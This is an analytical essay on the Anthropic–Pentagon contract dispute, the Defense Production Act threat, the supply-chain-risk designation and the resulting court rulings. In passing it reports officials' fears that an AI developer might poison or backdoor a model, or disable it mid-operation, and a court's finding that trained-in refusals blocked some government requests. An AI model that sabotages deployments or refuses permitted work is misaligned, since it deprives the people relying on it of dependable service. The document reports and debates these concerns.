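Hegseth never issued any of these orders, so the Act could have affected Anthropic only as a threat during the negotiations. The best evidence about the negotiations is the emails and draft contract language that Dario Amodei exchanged with Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public on 30 June in a 346-page court filing. They show that the two men disagreed about the usage restrictions long before Hegseth mentioned the Act and were still exchanging drafts after he had chosen the other penalty.

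### The missile question

The first serious quarrel came in early December, probably at a contract meeting on the 4th. Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), which Semafor published on the evening of the ultimatum. Anthropic responded that every draft it had proposed allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described the two sides' versions of the conversation as "starkly different".

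Michael has told the story several times, and the time available to stop the missile has grown from 90 seconds to two minutes. He gave his fullest version on the Ruthless Podcast in August. The military blogger CDR Salamander published a transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

In this version, Michael started with a drone swarm attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep. He asked whether the military could use AI to tell the drones from decoys and aim a laser at them, and Anthropic's people thought they could work on that. Then he asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile, with two minutes to shoot it down from space, and the answer was "call me". Michael said 20 people were in the room, including former soldiers who "were about to lose it".

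His account is believable. The part about the phone call also appears in his March court declaration, and a chief executive might say something like that when asked about a case nobody had written into the contract. Anthropic's response about its drafts could also be true, since Amodei may have given a poor answer in the meeting even though the written terms allowed missile defense. The written terms matter more to what the Pentagon could legally do, but the spoken answer helps explain why officials distrusted any exception that depended on Anthropic's judgment.

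CDR Salamander, who had planned operations in Kabul around limits that allied governments put on their troops, sympathized with Michael. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers but only 100 who could go on combat missions. A supplier's list of forbidden uses looks to officers who have worked that way like one more set of restrictions from people far from the fighting.

### The emails of January and February

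The talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei was ill in December, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which left Michael little room to grant exceptions. Five days later, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV".

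Amodei replied the next day, explaining in detail the limits Anthropic proposed. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He was in effect asking the Pentagon to treat the restrictions as a manufacturer's advice about its product, an argument that suited the weapons restriction better than the surveillance one.

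Michael called the restrictions "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted, according to Dellinger's Gizmodo article *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (2026). Michael also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

That last remark weakens his missile example. If Michael mainly wanted to be sure of stopping an incoming missile, permission for defensive uses would have been enough, and Anthropic said its drafts already gave that permission. He may have had a practical reason for refusing, since the same system can often defend a base or attack one. But his refusal also suggests that he objected to a supplier setting any limits at all.

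By mid-February the two men had met again and were arguing over wording. Late on Sunday 15 February, Amodei wrote to clarify some points because he thought Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". The newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the opening of this message in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*.

Both men also complained in their emails about "noise" in the press, which both sides had helped to create. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News stories quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Pentagon and then stop it from doing the Pentagon's work.

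### From the ultimatum to the deadline

After Hegseth's ultimatum on Tuesday 24 February, the Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress". On Thursday, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He had also explained that "all lawful uses" was inadequate because US law allows some domestic surveillance.

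Amodei published his refusal the same day. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he called some uses of AI "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do" and said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" and wrote that they did not change the company's position.

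Michael responded on X by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to personally control the US military. Workers at OpenAI and Google took Amodei's side in an open letter that night, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI also supplies the Pentagon, backed the administration the next day and wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization".

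Negotiations continued on Friday 27 February. The Pentagon was reportedly willing to remove some qualifying words that had worried Anthropic's team. But that afternoon the team learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and card payments. Anthropic refused.

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Agencies like the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, effective immediately. He called his decision final, and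 neither he nor Trump mentioned the Defense Production Act.

### The six months of continued supply

Hegseth also wrote in his post that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon for up to six months. This sounds like an order, but its legal basis is unclear. Neither he nor Trump cited statutory authority for their announcements, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

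The laws on supply-chain risk let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, not force one to stay. The Defense Production Act could have supported a priority order for the existing version of Claude, but nobody issued one. Trump may have meant the Act when he threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it was unhelpful, but the phrase could refer to almost any presidential power.

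The most likely basis was existing contracts combined with Anthropic's consent. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon and also supplied Claude through Palantir, and it had to honor its commitments until someone ended them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after formally notifying the company on 4 March. This weakened the basis, leaving only whatever Palantir and other partners were still entitled to and Amodei's repeated offers to help with an orderly switch.

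The military also needed less from Anthropic than Hegseth's wording implies, because the copies of Claude already on military systems would keep running. The company's cooperation mattered mostly for support and new models.

Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could have disrupted the transition more than Anthropic itself could. Palantir, a military contractor, was one of the military's sources of Claude, and a literal reading of his post required it to stop dealing with Anthropic at once. But the military kept using the model. A month later it was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

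On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September. The Pentagon thus got about six months of continued service, roughly what it could have demanded under a priority order.

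### "Very close here"

The negotiations continued after 27 February. On 2 March, Michael signed a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He thanked Amodei for being fast, said he had gone over the draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He added that he was running out of time.

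Anthropic received Hegseth's letters announcing the designation that same day. It did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit.

Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, may have hoped that a quick agreement would persuade Hegseth to withdraw the designation. Or the lawyers preparing the designation and the people negotiating the contract may have been working separately. Either way, Michael's email shows that he still thought a deal was possible five days after Hegseth had called his decision final.

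Also on 4 March, The Information made a deal less likely by publishing a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. He sent it hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, as OpenAI was announcing its own Pentagon deal. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it as "just straight up lies". He also wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

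On 5 March, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was negotiating with Michael again. Amodei apologized for the memo and wrote publicly that the previous several days had brought "productive conversations" about ways to serve the Pentagon within Anthropic's "two narrow exceptions", and about a smooth transition if that proved impossible. Michael then said on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

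### Why the talks failed

The talks therefore broke down twice, once on 27 February and again around 5 March, and probably for different reasons.

The unresolved clauses best explain the first breakdown. Amodei was still objecting to the Pentagon's language on 26 February, and the argument about bulk data continued the following afternoon. Careful drafting could not easily settle that argument, because "all lawful uses" includes analyzing data that agencies have legally bought. OpenAI's deal did not explicitly prohibit this either, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

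The remaining gap may have been small. Axios reported in late March that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been "within inches" of a deal. They were pushing for new talks, which gave them a motive for optimism, but Michael's email of 4 March supports their view. However, Axios was also told that Hegseth's bottom line was still "all lawful uses", which is incompatible with a firm ban on any lawful use. The negotiators might have found wording vague enough for both sides to sign, and then fought over its meaning.

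Michael's memorandum is the closest thing to an official Pentagon explanation. He wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The approval role refers to the phone call from the missile discussion. The last complaint concerns an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

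The complaint about publicity has some merit. Amodei refused in public a day before the deadline, while his negotiators were still working, which made it harder for Hegseth to compromise without appearing to lose. But Hegseth and Michael had been criticizing Anthropic in public for weeks, and officials had described the ultimatum to reporters within hours. Publicity also does little to explain why the two sides could not agree on a surveillance clause. It better explains why the Pentagon then acted so harshly, since it could have ended the contract without designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

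Hornstein, a reporter at The Information, saw the fight as partly about principle and partly a grudge match. Michael's posts about Amodei fit that description, but the private exchanges were more polite. Six days after calling Amodei a liar, Michael thanked him for his quick work. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, stated in a court declaration that conversations through 27 February "remained cordial and amicable", and Michael did not dispute it.

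Personal distrust probably mattered more in the second breakdown. Michael wrote "very close here" on the morning of 4 March and denied that any talks existed shortly after the staff memo came out. The timing suggests that the memo ended the revived talks, though the formal notice to Anthropic went out at the same time and may have ended them on its own.

Dellinger also notes that Michael owned stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. This was a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it changed the outcome, because Michael was demanding what Hegseth's January memorandum required of every supplier.

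OpenAI made it easier for the Pentagon to end the talks with Anthropic. In his March podcast interview, Michael said he had worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed the military. He then contacted OpenAI, which eventually reached a deal, and also brought xAI onto classified systems. Fortune reported that he wanted several suppliers on "the same exact terms". That gave him another reason to refuse the exceptions Anthropic wanted, because a promise to one company would have encouraged the others to ask for the same.

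OpenAI's deal probably affected the timing more than anything else. Without a replacement in sight, the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to extend the Friday deadline. The deal did not cause the original disagreement, which began months earlier. OpenAI also does not seem to have wanted Anthropic punished. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI representative said at a conference that the company was working to have the designation removed.

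### What the threat to use the Act changed

There is very little evidence that Hegseth's threat affected the talks, though nobody disputes that he made it. Neither Amodei nor Michael mentions the Act in the email passages quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gizmodo and The Next Web. This is only weak evidence that they ignored the threat, since the quoted passages are a small part of the filing and most date from before 24 February.

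Neither side visibly gave up its main position because of the Defense Production Act threat. Anthropic kept both restrictions on 26 February, and in early March Amodei was still describing them as the basis for any deal. The Pentagon offered new wording after the ultimatum, but it had already been trading drafts with Anthropic for months, and it still demanded "all lawful uses".

Anthropic was hard to threaten. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, it was content to continue under its existing contract but also willing to see the contract end. Losing the Pentagon's business would therefore not have been enough to move it, and Hegseth needed a worse penalty. But Anthropic told the court that giving up the two restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that believes this is likely to refuse an order and fight it in court,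 particularly if it thinks it has a good case.

The threat may have helped Amodei. He could make the Pentagon's position look unreasonable by calling the two penalties contradictory, without having to explain bulk data or autonomous weapons. The threat may also have made a compromise harder, because any concession by Anthropic that week would have looked like surrender. Both effects are guesses. The Friday deadline had a clearer effect than either penalty, because it forced a decision while the negotiators were still exchanging proposed wording.

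### Why the Pentagon chose the designation

Neither Hegseth's post nor the quoted parts of Michael's memorandum explain why the Pentagon dropped the Act, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances.

Convenience was probably one reason Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act. He could announce a designation himself, while using the Act would have been slower and might have required the Commerce Department's help. The order most likely to survive in court also would not have removed the usage restrictions.

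Michael's August interview suggests a better reason. He said the Pentagon was then "single-threaded" on Anthropic and needed time to bring in other vendors. If so, the Act makes most sense as a way to keep Claude running if Anthropic walked out before a replacement was ready. By Friday night the Pentagon hardly needed that protection, because OpenAI had agreed to a deal, Amodei had promised to help with a transition, and the copies of Claude on military systems were still working. This explanation is an inference, because Michael does not mention the Act in the published excerpt.

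Other parts of Michael's account are less reliable. He said Hegseth gave Anthropic a week, when the deadline was three days away. He also said that on the Thursday the company announced it was "pulling out" and compared Trump, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to dictators. Amodei's statement that day rejected the Pentagon's terms but offered to keep working with it, and the talks continued on Friday. Michael may have confused the statement with a much ruder staff memo that Amodei wrote after the talks collapsed. But these mistakes concern the order of events, and Michael's point about depending on a single supplier fits the rest of the evidence well.

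In his post, Trump said that the country neither needed nor wanted Claude. That would have made it hard for Hegseth to ask for an order under the Act compelling Anthropic to supply it, because such an order rests on the president's judgment that it would promote the national defense.

Hegseth also seems to have wanted to punish the company, which he accused of "arrogance and betrayal". An order under the Act would have been a poor punishment, because the Pentagon would have had to keep paying Anthropic while publicly insisting that it could not do without Claude. By contrast, the designation and the ban on contractors threatened Anthropic's business with thousands of other customers.

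## Whether the two threats contradict each other, in argument and in court

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei objected that one of Hegseth's threats labeled Anthropic a security risk while the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Six months later, a federal judge used nearly the same argument against the government. The argument is logically weaker than it sounds. It works better as evidence of what Hegseth believed, but even then it proves only part of what Anthropic needed to prove.

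### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. If the government used the Act on Anthropic, it would be claiming that national defense needs Claude.
2. If it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it would be claiming that Claude endangers national defense.
3. Nobody can sincerely believe both claims.
4. Hegseth therefore did not believe the grounds for at least one of his threats.

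Step 1 misdescribes the Act, which does not require the government to claim that it needs Claude. An order only has to be "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense, and Title I does not require anyone to declare a company essential. But Step 1 fairly describes what Hegseth said, because he used the word "essential" according to Sarah Heck's undisputed account of the meeting.

Step 2 is stronger than Amodei made it sound. Both designation laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is "necessary to protect national security" and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A secretary who signs that finding must believe that nothing milder than removal will work. But if an order under the Act was a real option on 24 February, Hegseth must have thought that the Pentagon could safely keep using Claude, even from a company that did not want to supply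 it on those terms.

Step 3 is the weakest, because a buyer can need a supplier it distrusts. After 2014, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia while still launching military satellites on rockets with Russian engines. After 27 February, the Pentagon similarly called Anthropic a risk but kept using Claude for months. Anthropic pointed out this tension when it asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But a military at war cannot replace software immediately, so continuing to use Claude does not prove that the Pentagon thought it was safe.

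Hegseth's defenders could also say that he threatened one penalty or the other, never both. This would be a good answer if the penalties were only punishments, but a designation depends on a fact about the supplier. A hospital can sincerely threaten a nurse with either a suspension or extra shifts, but not with either being quarantined as infectious or being made to work on the ward, because the quarantine depends on a fact about her health.

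Whether the threats conflict depends on which danger the Pentagon had in mind. If the danger was that a supplier had a say in military operations, they do not conflict. Either would have ended the "veto power" Hegseth complained about, an order under the Act by removing Anthropic's conditions and a designation by removing Anthropic as a supplier.

The two threats seriously conflict if the danger was sabotage, because someone who thinks a company might secretly poison its models would be unlikely to force that company to keep supplying them.

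### What the threats show about motive

The threat to use the Act is therefore decent evidence that Hegseth did not fear sabotage on 24 February. At the meeting, he also praised Claude's capabilities and never called the model unsafe or insecure.

He could have changed his mind before he signed the designation on 3 March, but the government's records do not show why he would have. Apart from one contractor's report dated 26 February, every document the government offered in support of the designation dates from 2 March or later. The judge found that the contractor's report contained no evidence of the supposed risks. Most of the incidents Emil Michael cited in his memorandum had happened before the meeting, and the main new event was Amodei's public refusal.

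Showing that Hegseth did not fear sabotage does not establish his actual motive. He may have wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government in public, a punishment the First Amendment forbids, or for refusing a contract term, which is much less clearly a free-speech matter.

The ultimatum supports the second explanation, because Hegseth tied both penalties to a contract clause two days before Amodei published his refusal. The same threat therefore helps Anthropic argue that the security finding was a pretext and helps the government argue that speech was not the cause. The two courts that heard the case disagreed mainly about which of these points mattered.

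### The two designation laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws with similar names for the risk but different definitions of it.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" covered information technology |
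| Warning to the supplier | The law requires none, but Congress must get an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic had to file in two courts because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge the designation under that law in its home district in California, along with Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

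Neither law gives the government a general power to punish a company. Just Security, a legal publication, described section 3252 as a narrow tool that lets the secretary bypass normal contracting rules to protect the most sensitive military systems. The section does not let him exclude a supplier from other agencies, or make contractors drop a supplier in work unrelated to those systems. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

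### How Judge Lin used the threat

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all three measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction. The injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. On 27 August, she decided most of the case in the company's favor in a 59-page ruling.

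Lin cited the threat to use the Act as evidence in two places. In her introduction, she wrote that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it". She listed this with two other facts she thought were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage: Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about a new model called Mythos.

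Lin returned to all three facts when she discussed a more lenient test, named *Pickering* after a 1968 Supreme Court case. Under it, a judge weighs a government employee's or contractor's right to speak against the government's legitimate interests. Lin held that the test did not apply, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under it anyway, partly because these facts undermined the government's claimed security interest.

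The threat therefore mattered only to a backup argument. Lin based her main finding of retaliation on the wording and timing of Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and it would stand even if she had never mentioned the Act. She also described the Act loosely, since it does not require a finding that a company is essential. This does little to weaken her reasoning, because she was using the threat to judge what Hegseth believed, and he had used the word "essential" himself.

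Michael's email is better evidence than the threat. He wrote it two days after signing his memorandum against Anthropic, so he must have known about the supposed danger. The government could answer that a deal would have removed the risk. But Michael had warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" from a "hostile party", and new contract language would not protect the Pentagon from those.

The Mythos talks are weaker evidence. On 7 April, after briefing officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. The government did not explain to Lin why it would work with a suspected saboteur. But all this happened after her injunction,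 and officials may have wanted a powerful new tool badly enough to accept a supplier they distrusted, so we can infer little from it about what Hegseth believed in early March.

### Lin's rulings

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government did not dispute the second point. It argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms silently.

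Lin rejected both arguments. She held that a company can speak on a matter of public importance while negotiating a contract, and she noted that Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology". The Pentagon had also operated under the two usage restrictions for two years without treating them as a security risk. She concluded that the government had been privately seeking a deal with Anthropic while publicly trying to punish it.

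The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company the designation. But Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the designation by accepting those terms.

**Due process.** The government had publicly called Anthropic a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. Lin found no urgency that could excuse this. A hearing could also have corrected Michael's mistaken assumption that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labeling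 it a Chinese military company.

Lin read the statute, section 3252, as covering covert attacks by adversaries, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

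The government's explanation had also changed. On 17 March Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. By August the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

Anthropic also argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled against this claim because the company had mentioned a few purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. The loss had little practical effect, since she found the same order unlawful as retaliation. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing to Anthropic or had taken only temporary steps.

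Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it for seven days. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

### Reactions to Lin's ruling

One objection to Lin's narrow reading of the statute is that a supplier that controls technology the military depends on can be a danger even if it never intends sabotage.

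This is a sensible concern for a military buyer, but it fits section 3252 poorly. The law refers to an "adversary", and its examples are sabotage and malicious functions. Anthropic also had no control over models already deployed. It could only set conditions for using them, and if the Pentagon disliked those conditions, it could buy from someone else.

Calvert (2026) sided with Lin in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Calvert wrote that the case showed the problems with officials making flimsy security allegations against a business and attacking it on social media.

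The government's best objection is that courts should defer to the Pentagon, which knows more than judges do about which suppliers might endanger military systems. Waiting for proof of sabotage could also mean waiting until it has happened. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference but found nothing specific to defer to. The government's lawyer hurt its case at the hearing by not giving a yes or no answer when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

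### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

Lin's March injunction did not cover the designation under section 4713. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that designation, and on 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused.

The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk and how urgent a threat must be to justify skipping the usual notice, NTD reported. They refused interim relief based on the balance of harms during a war, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

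The Pentagon argued in its 6 May brief that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion and had not retaliated, according to *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026). At the 19 May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess him at all, Bloomberg Government reported.

Anthropic had far more outside support than the government. Those who filed briefs for it included 149 former judges, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, Alan Rozenshtein, and groups of retired military officers and former national security officials. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief for the government.

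### The September decision

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined.

Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. He said that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, and that those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. He also cited a disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

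If an openly stated restriction can count as a supply-chain risk under the law, even without sabotage by Anthropic, then the Pentagon can consistently want Claude without its restrictions and consider Claude with them a danger. On this reading, Hegseth's two threats mostly don't contradict each other.

The text gives this reading some support, since Section 4713 covers "any person", not just adversaries, and includes ways to "deny" or "disrupt" the use of a system. But "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had underhanded conduct in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Almost all commercial software has limits on what it will do, so a broad reading could put many ordinary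 suppliers at risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for contractors.

Katsas rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. Lin, ruling on a different designation, had held that Anthropic had to get that chance beforehand. The different statutes explain part of this disagreement, since section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases.

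### The majority's answer on retaliation

Katsas agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed it, but he disagreed about what caused the exclusion. His argument, which appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Hegseth's post on 27 February was insulting, but Katsas thought it was mainly about that refusal.

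In this account, Katsas mentioned Hegseth's demand on 24 February but neither of the penalties that came with it, so he did not answer Lin's point that the threat to use the Act undercut the claimed fear of sabotage. He did not need to, because he had found a risk that did not depend on sabotage. The full ultimatum would have helped his argument about cause, since Hegseth had said that refusing the clause would trigger the penalties before Amodei made his public statement.

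Lin would reply that the dispute had already been widely reported by 24 February, when Hegseth first raised the designation. That is true, but it is weaker evidence than the direct link Hegseth drew between the clause and the penalty. Katsas has the better argument on the narrow question of why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own systems.

Lin has the better argument about the wider measures. Banning Claude at agencies with no national security role did nothing to get the Pentagon its contract clause, and neither did banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Both bans look like punishment, and both were part of the case before Lin but not the one before the D.C. Circuit. The two rulings therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest, though the judges plainly read Hegseth's post differently.

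The majority's reasoning also has a gap. Katsas gave three reasons for finding a risk, and two of them concern restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed those restrictions, yet Hegseth was willing to drop the designation if Anthropic signed. Katsas could answer that the disagreement over the contract was itself a risk, but that is a much weaker basis for finding that only exclusion would protect national security.

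Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision "confers virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. The Hesai case is probably Anthropic's most useful example for its argument about notice.

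The request for a full-court rehearing was still undecided in late November. Such rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant this one. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Lin issued her August decision. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and it would consider a different statute and broader measures. But it would face the same question of whether Hegseth was reacting to speech or to a refused contract term.

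For now, Anthropic's win in California does not return Claude to use at the Pentagon. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, and the Pentagon could choose other suppliers even without it. The ruling matters more for Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors. Before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

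No court has ruled on what the Defense Production Act would have let the government do to Anthropic, because Hegseth never issued an order under the Act for anyone to challenge. Lin's comments about the Act concern Hegseth's sincerity, not his powers.

If the government issued an order, each side could use findings from the case it lost. The government could cite Lin's finding that the usage restrictions are purely contractual. Anthropic could cite Katsas's description of restrictions built into Claude itself, which suggests that a Claude without them would be a different product.

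## The Act as leverage without an order, and its renewal in Congress

James Baker wrote that having a possible legal authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Rozenshtein quoted this remark the day after the ultimatum and thought it might explain what Hegseth was doing. Hegseth could succeed without winning in court if the threat worried Anthropic enough to change its terms.

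### How an unused power can work

Suppose an official asks a parts maker for a concession that would cost it $1 million, and mentions that the Act might apply. The company's lawyers think the company would probably defeat an order, but the fight would cost $3 million in fees and lost business, so the company gives in. Because the government never issues an order, no court decides whether the Act would have allowed one, and the next company threatened is just as unsure of the law. This may be one reason Baker found so few court cases under the Act.

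Rozenshtein suggested that the legal uncertainty "may itself be the point". Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could remove usage restrictions from a contract. But uncertainty also deters the government. If Hegseth had issued an order and lost in court, every other supplier would have known that it could refuse too.

The Act's criminal penalties add to the pressure, but they probably mattered less to Anthropic than one might expect, because the company could have obeyed an order under protest while it sued.

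Hegseth's deadline gave Anthropic much less time to answer the threat than the Commerce Department's rules would have given it to answer a rated order. Anthropic would also have struggled to get a judge to block an order that had not yet been issued.

Anthropic's main rivals had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Having other suppliers made it more believable that the Pentagon would drop Anthropic, but it weakened the threat to force the company to stay, because the Pentagon had less need to do so.

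### Why the threat did not move Anthropic

Anthropic refused partly because it cared more about the two restrictions than about the contract. The threat also had a weakness, since the most likely order would have removed the same two restrictions that Hegseth was asking Anthropic to give up.

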